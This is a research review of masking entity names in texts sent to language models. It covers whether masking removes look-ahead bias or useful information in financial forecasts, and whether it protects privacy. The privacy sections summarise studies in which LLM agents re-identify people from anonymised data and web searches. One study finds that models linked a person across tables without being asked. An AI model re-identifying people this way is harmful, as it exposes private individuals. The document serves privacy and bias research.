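*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested how reliably software can restore names after two small models wrote summaries and reply letters based on invented British and Russian documents. In 760 answers about the British documents, the models altered 65 labels, but the software recognised and restored all of them. Russian names were harder to restore because they change form with their grammatical role. The software failed to restore about 5% of the name labels correctly, mostly because it produced the wrong form of a surname.

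The models also sometimes invented labels. One wrote 106 that the software had never issued, often ORG_2 for an organisation the document didn't name. No program can restore these, because they don't correspond to anything in the original. Beskorovainyi developed the software being tested, but published the test documents and scoring rules before running the final test.

### Does it help to tell the model?

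Warning GPT-4o mini that information might be missing made no consistent difference on MedQA, MuSR or RGB. Deußer and colleagues tried two notices at the start of masked prompts. The shorter one said that "some context may be missing" and asked the model to answer as accurately as possible. The longer one added that all sensitive entities had been removed.

This is not surprising, since a label such as LOC-1 already makes it clear that a name is missing, and the notices didn't include what the label stood for. They also left out that the same label always refers to the same entity, so a more specific instruction might still help. Wang and colleagues got much better results when they listed several things each placeholder could stand for than when they used bare placeholders.

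### Clinical and legal texts

Personal details often have little bearing on a diagnosis. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three small models decide which of eight broad disease groups appeared in 250 Spanish case reports. Replacing personal details with either realistic alternatives or asterisks changed average accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

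The kind of placeholder did matter for identifying the patient's age group. Accuracy changed by at most 2.4 points with a commercial tool's replacements, by 5 to 7 points with asterisks, and by 14 to 23 points with a program that chose new ages at random. Without the age, a model can still use any other clues in the report, but a false age may mislead it. Bao and colleagues work for the company that makes the commercial tool. The tool replaced only 52% of the marked personal details in these reports, so more thorough masking could have larger effects.

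In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three classifiers on original case texts to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then tested them on masked texts. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1 with both the original texts and category labels, 0.85 with random strings and 0.84 with rows of X's. No classifier lost more than 0.03 with any mask, even though the texts contained an average of 86 private details each. Shared labels probably did little harm because the verdict depended more on what had happened than on telling every person apart. But these were small models trained for this one task, so a general language model might respond differently to the masked texts.

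## Does a weaker result mean that bias was removed or that information was lost?

If a model predicts worse once the names are hidden, the names were helping it, but the drop doesn't show whether that help was legitimate. The model may have remembered what happened next, which no forecaster could have known at the time, or it may have used background knowledge that any analyst would bring to the text.

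Wu and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a retailer close to bankruptcy, the announcement suggests that the trouble is getting worse. At a very profitable technology company that is reorganising, investors may welcome it as a sign of cost control. After masking, both announcements might read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", which gives the model no basis for rating them differently.

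Names can also mislead a model, so hiding them can change its predictive power in three ways:

original − masked = L + I − H

A weaker result after masking means only that L + I is larger than H, where L is the advantage from look-ahead bias, I is the value of the legitimate information that masking removes, and H is the harm that the names did by distracting the model. Glasserman and Lin's "distraction effect" combines I and H. L should be zero for events after the model's cutoff, so a weaker result there suggests that masking removed legitimate information.

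### A test with two scores

Wu and colleagues formalise the problem in the September 2026 version of their paper. Each document gets a score R from its original text and a score A from its masked text. They rescale both so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and write ρ for the correlation between them. The masked score then has two parts:

A = ρR + u

The first part is what the masked score shares with the original score. The second part, u, is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with R by construction.

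The outcome Y depends on the original score as follows:

Y = μ + βR + ε

Here μ is a constant, β is how much the outcome rises for each standard deviation increase in the original score, and ε is the part of the outcome that neither score predicts. The important assumption is that the masked score contains nothing useful that the original score lacks, so u is pure noise.

It follows that the masked score should have a slope of ρβ when used alone, which is smaller than β because ρ is less than 1, and a slope of zero in a regression that includes both scores. If masking had mainly removed a harmful distraction, the masked score would contain information that the original score lacked, and its slope in the joint regression should be positive.

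### Predicting credit downgrades

In their main test, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls and estimate the probability that S&P would lower the company's credit rating within twelve months. The 2,488 calls took place between November 2023 and December 2024, after the model's October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o-mini scored each call in its original form, with spaCy's labels, and after entity neutering.

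The regressions control for nine financial measures, including debt and profitability, and compare each company only with others in the same industry and quarter. In the table, a slope of 0.061 means that companies with a score one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded.

| Text | Score used alone | Masked score, with the original score included |
|---|---|---|
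| Original | 0.061 | – |
| spaCy labels | 0.047 | −0.012 |
| Entity neutering | 0.049 | −0.007 |

Both masked scores predicted downgrades, but less well than the original score. In the joint regressions, their slopes did not differ significantly from zero, while the original score's slope remained large, at 0.073 and 0.068. Masking therefore seems to have removed more legitimate information from these calls than any distraction it removed.

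The size of the loss fits the theory less neatly. The correlation between the original score and each masked score was about 0.90, so the predicted slope is

ρβ = 0.90 × 0.061 ≈ 0.055

The observed slopes, 0.047 and 0.049, are lower. But the formula describes a regression with no controls. Controls can account for part of what the two scores share and leave the noise in u untouched, so that noise makes up more of what remains. Suppose they accounted for 40% of the variation in the original score and none of the noise. The expected slope would then be

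(0.90 × 0.6 × 0.061) / (0.90² × 0.6 + 0.19) ≈ 0.049

where 0.19 is the variance of u. The observed slopes also have standard errors of about 0.010, so the difference from 0.055 could be chance. The results support the direction of the prediction but are too imprecise to test its exact size.

The two kinds of masking reduced predictive power by about the same amount, although one hid the companies much better. GPT-4o-mini could still name two thirds of the companies when spaCy's labels replaced the names, but fewer than one in ten after neutering. If the loss came mainly from not knowing which company was speaking, spaCy's version should have kept more of the predictive power. Either the model made little use of identities it had to infer, or much of the lost information was in other details.

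### The anonymisation gap

These slopes describe an average loss, which may be large for some documents and negligible for others. To measure it for a single document, Wu and colleagues define the anonymisation gap:

gap = |A/ρ − R|

Dividing by ρ corrects for the general shrinkage of the masked score. If ρ is 0.90 and a call has a masked score of 0.9, the corrected score is 1. The gap is 0 if the original score is also 1, and 1 if the original score is 2.

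If u is symmetric noise, unrelated to R, the masked score's slope among documents with a gap of g should be

β / (ρ(1 + g²))

If β is 0.061 and ρ is 0.90, the slope would be 0.068 for documents with no gap and 0.034 for documents with a gap of 1. The data showed the same general pattern. In calls from November 2022 to December 2024, a gap one standard deviation above average reduced the slope by about 37% for spaCy's labels and 24% for neutered text.

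Researchers can calculate the gap without knowing any outcomes, so they can use it to find documents that masking may have damaged. But the gap only measures how much the two scores disagree, and either score could be the cause. In a document from before the cutoff, the original score may be the distorted one, because it contains hindsight. The negative relationship between gap and slope doesn't show that errors in the masked score cause the disagreement either, because two equally noisy scores would also disagree most where either of them was badly wrong.

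Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary variation between runs, which researchers could measure by scoring each original document twice.

### Which details mattered?

To find out which category of entity held the lost information, Wu and colleagues restored one category at a time and kept the other three replaced with spaCy's labels.

| Text | Slope for downgrades |
|---|---|
| Everything masked | 0.047 |
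| Places restored | 0.049 |
| Products, events, laws and similar restored | 0.051 |
| People, organisations and nationalities restored | 0.058 |
| Numbers and dates restored | 0.058 |
| Original | 0.061 |

Restoring the numbers recovered 0.011 of the 0.014 lost to masking, and restoring the people and organisations recovered the same amount. These gains add up to more than the entire loss, so the two categories must partly contain the same information. For example, a model given the company's name may be able to estimate its debts roughly, and a model given the debts may not need the name. The ranking of the categories is uncertain, though, because the differences between them are no larger than the standard errors.

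The result for numbers is more useful to someone who needs to hide the company. Restoring numbers can preserve much of the signal without naming anyone, whereas restoring people and organisations puts the company's name back in the text. Exact figures can still reveal the company's identity, however.

### Different evidence or a different reading?

Masking could weaken a prediction by hiding the relevant passages or by changing how the model interprets them. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these effects using ten factors that S&P considers when rating companies, such as competitive position and liquidity. For each factor, GPT-4o-mini gave a risk score from 0 to 1 and quoted the passage that best supported it. The model could leave a factor blank if the call contained no evidence on it.

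The number of supported assessments fell by only about 4%, from 18,985 to 18,245 with spaCy's labels and 18,293 after neutering. Supported assessments of country risk fell by 46% and 40%, presumably because masking hides the names of countries. The model also often cited different passages. In assessments of competitive position, only 34% of the original quotations had a match after masking with spaCy's labels, and 30% after neutering.

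The researchers use "evidence displacement" for cases where a supporting passage disappears or is replaced, and "interpretive distortion" for cases where the model cites the same passage but scores it differently. They averaged the factor scores for each call and then built two hybrids. The first used the passages chosen from the masked text, but kept the original scores for any passage the model cited in both the original and masked texts. The second used the passages chosen from the original text, but took the scores for the shared passages from the masked text.

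Let F be how well each version predicts downgrades, measured by adjusted R², a standard measure of fit. The loss due to displaced evidence is

½ × [(F_original − F_new passages) + (F_new scores − F_masked)]

The effect of changing the passages can depend on whether the scores have already been changed, so the formula averages the effect over both orders. This method, known as a Shapley decomposition, attributed about 41% of the loss to displaced evidence and 59% to altered readings for both kinds of masking.

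However, those percentages split a very small drop in fit, from 0.226 to 0.218 with either kind of masking, so modest errors in the four values of F could change them considerably. The model might also choose a different passage or score if it read the same original call again. In neutered text, paraphrasing can make a quotation from the same passage look new. The 41% and 59% are therefore best read only as a sign that both effects occur.

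Masking with spaCy's labels also raised the model's average risk scores for debt, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity by three to four percentage points. An equal rise for every company would not have affected the predictions, because the regression compares companies with one another. It could still matter to someone who uses the scores directly, for instance to flag every company above a fixed level of risk.

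### Did the original scores contain hindsight?

The results from after the cutoff show that masking can remove information, but not how much look-ahead bias it might remove from earlier calls. Wu and colleagues therefore added calls from November 2022 to October 2023. If the model had learned about later downgrades in training, its scores should have predicted them unusually well in that period. The test is a regression with an interaction:

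Y = d₀ + d₁S + d₂P + d₃(S × P) + e

S is either of the two scores, and P is 1 for calls before the cutoff and 0 for later ones. The slope on S is d₁ after the cutoff and d₁ + d₃ before it, so look-ahead bias should make d₃ positive. The estimates of d₃ were −0.005 for the original score, −0.009 for spaCy's labels and −0.010 for neutered text, and none was statistically significant.

A call in October 2023 could precede a downgrade as late as October 2024, which the model could not have learned about in training. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only the downgrades in the three months after each call. Again, d₃ was slightly negative and not significant.

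An insignificant result doesn't prove there was no bias. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.037 to 0.027 for the original score's d₃ in the first test. Look-ahead bias could therefore have raised the slope by around 40% without the test detecting it, and the three-month version is no more precise relative to its slope. The test can still rule out a large leak. If a score has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, and hindsight adds a tenth of the part that no one could have predicted, its slope would rise from 0.2 to about 0.29 under the researchers' model, an increase of nearly half.

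The cutoff may also be less exact than the test requires. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents in finance, cites evidence that a model's effective cutoff can come months before the date its developer reports. If so, some calls classed as earlier would have had little chance of contamination, which would dilute any bias in that group. This would not undermine the main comparison, because an earlier cutoff only reduces the chance of contamination in the later calls.

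The test also assumes that, without look-ahead bias, the relationship between scores and outcomes would have been the same in both periods. This assumption appears to fail for share prices. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to sentiment and share-price reactions, d₃ was −0.553 and clearly significant, compared with a later slope of 2.506. Look-ahead bias can't produce a negative value in their model, so they treat the test as uninformative for share prices. A similar but smaller change in the downgrade data could have hidden some bias.

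Comparing the original and masked scores within each period partly avoids this problem, since a general change should affect both. If hindsight had helped the original score, its advantage should have been larger before the cutoff. For downgrades, its advantage over the spaCy-masked score was 0.018 before the cutoff and 0.014 after. For share prices, it was 0.08 before and 0.15 after. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, which is consistent with little look-ahead bias. But spaCy's labels left many companies recognisable, so both scores could reflect some hindsight.

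Greve and Sablica cite other work on earnings calls, by Sarkar and Vafa (2024), which found such bias when language models analysed companies' risks.

### Asking the model what it remembers

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, by Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan, tests whether a model forecasts better when it seems to have memorized the outcome. It uses this test instead of comparing periods.

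On July 28, 2020, news came out that Kodak would receive a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's closing price had gone up or down on July 29. The prompt contained the company's name, its ticker and the date, but no headline. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and it gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

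They call the total probability of the two definite answers the lookahead propensity:

M = P(up) + P(down)

If the model gives "up" a probability of 0.5, "down" 0.3 and "unknown" 0.2, M is 0.8. M measures how much probability the model gives to a definite answer, whether or not that answer is right.

In a separate prompt, the model read the headline and judged it good, neutral or bad for the share price, which gives a score s of 1, 0 or −1. The two measures then go into one regression:

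next-day return = company effect + date effect + φs + ηM + δ(s × M) + error

The slope of the headline score is φ when the model's output indicates no memory of the outcome and φ + δ when it indicates memory with complete certainty. A positive δ means the headline scores predict returns better where the output indicates memory of the outcome, which is the pattern look-ahead bias would produce.

For 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, φ was 0.141 and δ was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64. A one-point increase in the headline score was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when M was 0 and 0.30 points higher when M was 1. M averaged 0.41, so if δ reflects only hindsight, hindsight accounted for about a third of the average slope.

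Gao, Jiang and Yan also had the model read the first 1,000 words of earnings calls and predict whether companies would invest more. They compared these predictions with capital spending two quarters later, using 106,994 calls from 2006 to 2020. The slope was 0.534 when M was 0 and almost twice as large when M was 1, though the t-statistic for δ was only 2.01.

They report that an increase of one standard deviation in M raised the effect of the model's prediction by about 12%. But the model rarely claimed to remember a company's investment, and M averaged only 0.028. Hindsight would therefore account for less than 3% of the average slope, and this figure is a better measure than the 12% of how much hindsight inflated the results overall.

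### Does the recall test detect memory?

Some evidence suggests that M reflects memory. M fell to almost zero for dates after Llama's cutoff in December 2023. The recalled direction, P(up) − P(down), also predicted returns without any headline, but only in the half of the sample where M was higher.

Even there, the model's memory was poor enough that many of its confident answers must have been wrong. A one-unit increase in the recalled direction went with a return about 0.31 points higher. With perfect recall, the figure should have been close to the average size of a daily price movement, which was at least 0.8 points in this sample.

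Market volatility could also explain the positive δ. M averaged about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic caused large price movements and the same news may have moved share prices more than usual. The regression lets the effect of a headline vary with M, and in one version also with the model's confidence in its verdict, but not with volatility. Some of the apparent hindsight could therefore be the stronger effect of news in volatile periods.

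The researchers repeated the tests on data from after the cutoff, and δ was no longer significant. This is weaker support than it seems, because M was below 0.0001 for every headline in that sample and hardly varied. In the investment data, the recalled direction unexpectedly still predicted capital spending after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98, although the model could not have learned the outcomes in training. These tiny probabilities may have reflected something else, such as which companies usually invest heavily.

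The headline results also show how a comparison across the cutoff can miss look-ahead bias. The average slope of the headline score was 0.21 before the cutoff and 0.44 after it. Wu and colleagues' test would probably give a negative d₃ for these data, and so no sign of bias, even though the recall test detects some within the earlier period. Whatever made headlines more predictive in 2024 could easily have outweighed the loss of hindsight.

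The two papers are therefore compatible. One finds that masking removes useful information from text after the cutoff, and the other finds signs of hindsight in forecasts from before the cutoff. In a backtest, L and I could both be positive. The difference between original and masked results would then overstate the look-ahead bias, unless distraction did enough harm to offset the lost information.

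Gao, Jiang and Yan go further and argue that hiding names doesn't work because the memories remain in the model. They base this conclusion on equations rather than an experiment. The equations treat the influence of memory as fixed, but a model that doesn't recognise a company has no obvious way to recall what happened to it. They themselves advise rerunning the test to see whether masking works.

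This kind of test could help separate the two explanations for a weaker result. A researcher would score the masked headlines but still measure M with the company's name and the date. If masking removed only hindsight, δ would shrink and φ would not change. If it removed legitimate information, φ would also fall, because the scores would predict less well even where the model remembered nothing.

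### Why did hiding names help in one study and hurt in another?

Glasserman and Lin found that trading on headlines was more profitable without names, whereas Wu and colleagues found that masking weakened predictions. The mixed trading results from after the cutoff weaken this contrast. In that period, hiding names raised the strategy's returns on the Thomson Reuters headlines and lowered them on the web headlines, but neither difference was significant at the usual level. Bets against companies, one half of the strategy, did earn significantly more without names on the Thomson Reuters headlines, at 12 basis points a day compared with 4 (p = 0.032).

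The later Thomson Reuters gain for the strategy as a whole is also uncertain because two sets of results are hard to reconcile. The simple average daily return was 6.07 basis points with names and 12.23 without, but in a separate regression that removes the effect of the overall market, the averages were 3.77 and 3.54. The strategy without names hardly moved with the market, so removing the market's effect should have changed its average very little.

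The two studies also measure slopes on different scales. Wu's team reports the effect of one standard deviation of the score, while the trading study reports the effect of one point. With names hidden, GPT-3.5 took a position on 26% of the earlier Thomson Reuters headlines instead of 33%, so its scores varied less and one point was larger relative to their spread. Adjusting for the smaller spread reduces the advantage of the masked scores from 33% to roughly 17%.

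What remains could have several causes, some of which the studies have partly tested.

Masking weakened results much more for predicting credit downgrades than for explaining share prices. When earnings calls were masked using spaCy's labels, the slope fell by 23% for downgrades and by 6% for the share-price reaction, from 2.487 to 2.331. A credit rating depends heavily on lasting features of a company, such as its size and debts, so knowing which company is speaking helps predict a downgrade. Share prices already reflect what investors know about a company, and their short-term movements depend more on new information.

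The masked score also contained some information of its own about share prices. In the joint regression, its slope was 0.775 and the original score's was 1.822, and both were significant. This contradicts the assumption that u is pure noise, and it explains why the masked score did better alone than the formula predicts (ρβ is about 2.15 here). The masked score also added information when Wu and colleagues used calls to predict investment, sales growth and growth in value added. It added nothing significant only when they predicted the volatility of share prices. Masking may have removed some distraction in the other tasks as well, but a second, partly independent reading of the same call could also help by averaging out errors.

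The share-price measures differ too. For calls and headlines that came out before the market closed, Wu and colleagues used that day's return, which can include price movements from before the news. The trading strategy bought or sold only after the headline, so its returns were what a trader could still have earned.

The length of the text may matter, because a long call gives the model more context to lose. Yahoo Finance headlines provide a partial test. Across 52,716 of them, masking hid 38% of the text but reduced the slope by less than 2%, from 0.439 to 0.432. When both scores were in the regression, the original score had a larger slope than the masked one, 0.314 against 0.131. These results are much closer to the trading results than the downgrade findings are. However, headlines and calls differ in more than length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

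The two studies' results may differ because they hid different details. The trading study hid only the company and its products, leaving figures such as profits and deal values in the headlines. Wu's team hid those figures along with people, places and dates. Restoring the numbers recovered most of the loss for downgrades and over half of it for share-price reactions to earnings calls. This supports the explanation, but the other three categories stayed masked in every version with numbers restored. Neither study hid only the company's name and products in an earnings call, which would be the closest match to the trading study.

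GPT-3.5 may have been unusually easy to distract. When Wu and colleagues masked the calls, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model, also lost predictive power, so the loss is not peculiar to GPT-4o-mini. The slope for downgrades fell from 0.058 to 0.049 with GPT-4o and from 0.070 to 0.046 with o3-mini. But Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5, and Glasserman and Lin tested only GPT-3.5, so the role of the model remains unclear.

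Company size may explain why the results differ. Hiding names helped most clearly among S&P 500 companies, where a model has the most general knowledge to misapply. Wu's team used the Russell 3000, which also includes much smaller companies. Splitting those results by company size would test this explanation.

Glasserman and Lin acknowledge that a small company's name may be useful in short-term trading. If few of the company's shares are available to borrow for short selling, bad news may have less effect on the price, and a model could have learned which companies this applies to. After the cutoff, bets against companies in the web headlines earned 23 basis points a day with names and 10 without, but the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.075). Before the cutoff, such bets earned more with the names hidden.

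## Does replacing names also protect privacy?

Replacing names keeps them from the company that runs the model, but the rest of the text can still reveal who it describes. How well replacing names protects privacy depends on who might read the masked text and what else they know or can look up.

### The privacy pipeline

A clinic that wants a commercial model to help with a patient's letter can use a pipeline with four steps:

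1. Software on the clinic's own computers finds the personal details in the letter.
2. It replaces each detail with a label and records the pair in a table.
3. The clinic sends the masked letter to the remote model.
4. The software looks up the labels in the model's reply and puts the original details back.

Deußer and colleagues followed much the same steps in their benchmark tests. An invented letter might begin:

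> Rosa Lindmark, born March 14, 1971, keeps bees in Tarn Hollow. She has had chest pain since a fall on May 2.

The remote model would receive:

> PERSON_1, born DATE_1, keeps bees in PLACE_1. She has had chest pain since a fall on DATE_2.

| Who | What they can learn directly |
|---|---|
| The clinic | Everything |
| The model's operator, or anyone who breaks into its logs | A woman who keeps bees has had chest pain since a fall |
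| A thief with only the table | Rosa Lindmark is probably a patient of this clinic, with some dates and a place |
| A thief with the table and the masked letter | Everything in the letter |

The clinic has to do the masking itself, because an online masking service would receive the original letter. It also has to protect the table that links labels to names. If one table covers several years of letters, a single leak can unmask them all. The clinic can limit the damage by making a new table for each request and deleting it after restoring the names in the reply. It could instead calculate each label from the name with a public formula, but then anyone with a list of local residents could put the list through the same formula and look for matching labels.

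### Different names and different adversaries

Suppose a customer named Ada Brenning complains that Apple refused to repair her phone. To keep a model's opinion of Apple from affecting its assessment, one only needs to hide "Apple". Protecting Brenning's privacy means hiding her name instead, so a tool designed for one purpose can fail completely at the other.

| | Keeping knowledge out of an answer | Protecting privacy |
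|---|---|---|
| Names that matter most | Famous companies, people and products | Often people the public has never heard of |
| Adversary | The model's own memory | Anyone who obtains the text |
| Information available to the adversary | What the model learned in training | The web, other records, personal acquaintance |
| How long the mask has to work | For one answer | As long as a copy of the text exists |
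| Cost of a missed name | One distorted answer, perhaps among thousands | Possibly lasting harm to a person |

The tests of whether a model recognises a masked company mostly relied on what the model had learned in training. Such a test would understate the privacy risk to Rosa Lindmark. A model has probably learned nothing about her, but an agent with web access might find a local newspaper's report about a beekeeper's fall.

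### How well can models identify people?

Language models can often infer a writer's age, location or sex from text without names, according to *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Identifying the writer also requires finding the one person who fits all the clues.

In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few known ratings could be enough to find a person's record in the film ratings that Netflix had released without names for a prize competition. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with language models in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They drew 1,000 users at random and gave the model a few ratings from one of them, after changing about half the scores by a star and shifting the dates by up to 21 days. The model had to find that user's record among the 1,000.

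With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical method when it allowed for date errors of up to 14 days. The classical method reached 60.2% when it allowed for 21 days, which matched the changes to the data. Claude 4.5 found only 53.3%, so the advantage was specific to GPT-5. With four or more ratings, both models and the classical method found over 90%. In all these tests, the right record was always in a fixed list, which makes the task easier than naming a stranger.

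For the harder task, Ko and colleagues replaced names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations with placeholders, then gave the conversations to a Gemini agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named one person by combining clues about affiliation, location, research topic and career dates. For most of the conversations, it could only narrow the search to a broad group. The conversations came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 people, who may have been easier to find online than ordinary users. One success isn't enough to estimate how often the agent would succeed, but it shows that placeholders alone don't guarantee anonymity.

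A model may identify someone without being asked to. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked a harmless question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. The questions required information from both tables, so comparing records was a natural step. A privacy instruction reduced the rates to 7%, 5% and 0%, but it also cut task completion by 5 to 10 percentage points.

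In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, summarised what each had written, and removed names, usernames and links. An agent with web search correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and mostly gave no name in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

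These users were unusually easy to find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their real names to an account probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay hidden. The summaries also kept institutions and the names of people connected to the user, which a careful masking tool would remove.

A test closer to real conditions used interviews that Anthropic had redacted before publishing. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It proposed a name for 11, and the researchers judged nine of these correct, though they could not fully verify them. Scientists are relatively easy to identify this way because their publications describe their work in detail. By contrast, Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models struggled to identify people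 in anonymised court decisions.

A proposed name can also be wrong, and this becomes more likely when few of the people in the texts can be found at all. Let π be the share who can be found. Among them, the model names a share T correctly and a share F wrongly. Among the others, it gives a share N some name, which is always wrong. The share of its proposed names that are correct is

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

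Suppose T is 0.5 and both F and N are 0.05. If everyone can be found, 91% of the proposed names are correct, but this falls to 50% if only one person in ten can be found. A model can avoid many of these errors by proposing a name only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimated from tests on Reddit profiles that a model could identify about 9% of the findable users at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 could be found.

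Models seem to re-identify people largely by reasoning. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, more reasoning by GPT-5.2 raised the share of correct matches from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision. Memorised posts may have helped, but they don't easily explain why more reasoning improved the result. So choosing a model that knows nothing about the people in the text would not be enough to protect them.

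### How well do masking tools work?

Developers have usually tested masking tools by counting how many of the marked details the tools remove. This method treats every detail as equally revealing. A tool could remove a patient's sex and home state, miss the exact date of birth, and still score two out of three.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured whether someone could still identify a person from a text after a tool had masked it. They took combinations of details from American census data, such as date of birth, occupation and marital status, and added an invented direct identifier, such as a name or phone number. They used GPT-4.1 to turn these into conversations with doctors, chatbots and colleagues. After the tool had masked each text, they used GPT-4.1 again to try to recover the details.

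The researchers counted a person as identified if a direct identifier was recovered. Otherwise, they used population statistics to estimate the chance of picking the right person from the recovered details, and counted the person as identified if that chance was above one in five. This roughly means that fewer than five people in the United States would fit the details. The table gives the share of people identified for some of the twelve tools.

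| Tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure, a Microsoft service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Presidio, also from Microsoft | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all twelve tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

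Tools based on named-entity recognition often missed direct identifiers written in an unusual form, such as slang or an oddly formatted number. When details were in standard form, the tools usually caught the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations of other details. Azure had the lowest average for stated details, but this was partly because it deleted many harmless words.

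GPT-4.1 removed less of the surrounding text, but a clinic that sends letters to GPT-4.1 for masking has already disclosed them to another company. A small model such as Llama 3.1 8B can run on the clinic's own computers, though it protected people less well here.

These percentages don't describe the general population, because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details made them easy to single out. But GPT-4.1 is no longer a strong model, and it couldn't search the web during the test. The researchers tried newer models as attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess. A determined attacker with a current model might identify more people.

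Krčo and colleagues also tested a method that resembles entity neutering but is designed to hide personal details. When they listed all 15 kinds of detail used in the benchmark, the method reduced the identification rate to 2% for standard forms and 18% for unusual ones. When they listed only five of the 15, chosen at random, the rates were 44% and 64%. So repeated rewriting works well only if someone has anticipated which details might be revealing.

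That is harder in a country the developers did not have in mind. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the benchmark to Malaysia, using local names, addresses and identity numbers in conversations written in Malaysian English and Malay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the attacker. The table gives the identification rates for standard and unusual forms. Its last column gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the original wording remains.

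| Tool | Malaysian English | Malay | BLEU in Malay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% / 91% | 100% / 96% | 1.00 |
| Presidio | 40% / 50% | 52% / 28% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% / 59% | 42% / 83% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the Anthropic prompt | 21% / 24% | 20% / 37% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with another prompt, Rescriber | 21% / 31% | 8% / 37% | 0.77 |

Presidio destroyed most of the Malay text and still left many people identifiable. OpenAI's filter preserved the text but missed many details in unusual forms. Claude Haiku did best overall, though with 100 texts per setting, differences of a few points between its two prompts are weak evidence that one prompt is better. Missing a single local identifier can reveal several personal details, since a Malaysian identity number contains the holder's date of birth, a state code and sex.

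### Where the two purposes conflict

Some measures serve both purposes. Turning off a model's web search stops it from looking up a company's later results or a patient's name, but doesn't stop other people who obtain the text from doing so. Removing unusual details that are irrelevant to the task, such as Rosa Lindmark's beekeeping, also helps with both.

A model reasons much better when each person has a distinct label, as the benchmark tests showed, but keeping the same label across documents can weaken privacy. If Lindmark is PATIENT_17 in every letter, anyone who obtains the letters can link them and combine the clues. Lermen and colleagues measured how much extra material can help with identification by matching Reddit users' profiles using the films they discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with at least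 ten.

A larger collection of text also gives the masking tool more chances to miss something. If it misses each identifier with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In RAT-Bench, a tool called TEM, which replaces words with random alternatives, missed 33% of direct identifiers when each text contained one. The formula predicts that TEM would miss at least one identifier in 86% of texts with five, but it actually did so in 94%.

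A reasonable compromise is to keep labels consistent within a prompt and change them for the next one. The model can then follow who did what, but the labels no longer connect separate prompts. This doesn't work if the task is to trace one patient's illness through ten letters. All ten letters must use the same label for the patient, so anyone who obtains the prompt can also tell that they concern the same person.

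Numbers create a similar problem, because the same figure can identify a person and carry the meaning of the text. Krčo and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. In an area with 8,000 residents aged up to 80, there are about 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If people were spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be

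(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87

Replacing the date of birth with an age in years leaves only 160 combinations, each shared by about 50 people. This removes almost nothing a doctor needs to assess Lindmark's chest pain. For a newborn, however, the age in days can be medically important, and rounding it to a year would remove that information.

The choice between labels and realistic false names can also involve a trade-off between the two purposes. If a tool misses a real name, a reader may not be able to pick it out among false names, but it is obvious among labels. However, a false name can suggest a sex or an ethnic background and so affect the model's answer, which a neutral label is meant to prevent.

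### Is masked text still personal data in the EU?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Data are pseudonymised if nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. In the clinic's case, this information includes the table of labels. The GDPR still applies to pseudonymised data, at least for whoever holds that information, but not to anonymous data.

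Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost and time required and the technology available. Deleting the table would therefore not automatically make Lindmark's letter anonymous, because someone might still identify her from the remaining details.

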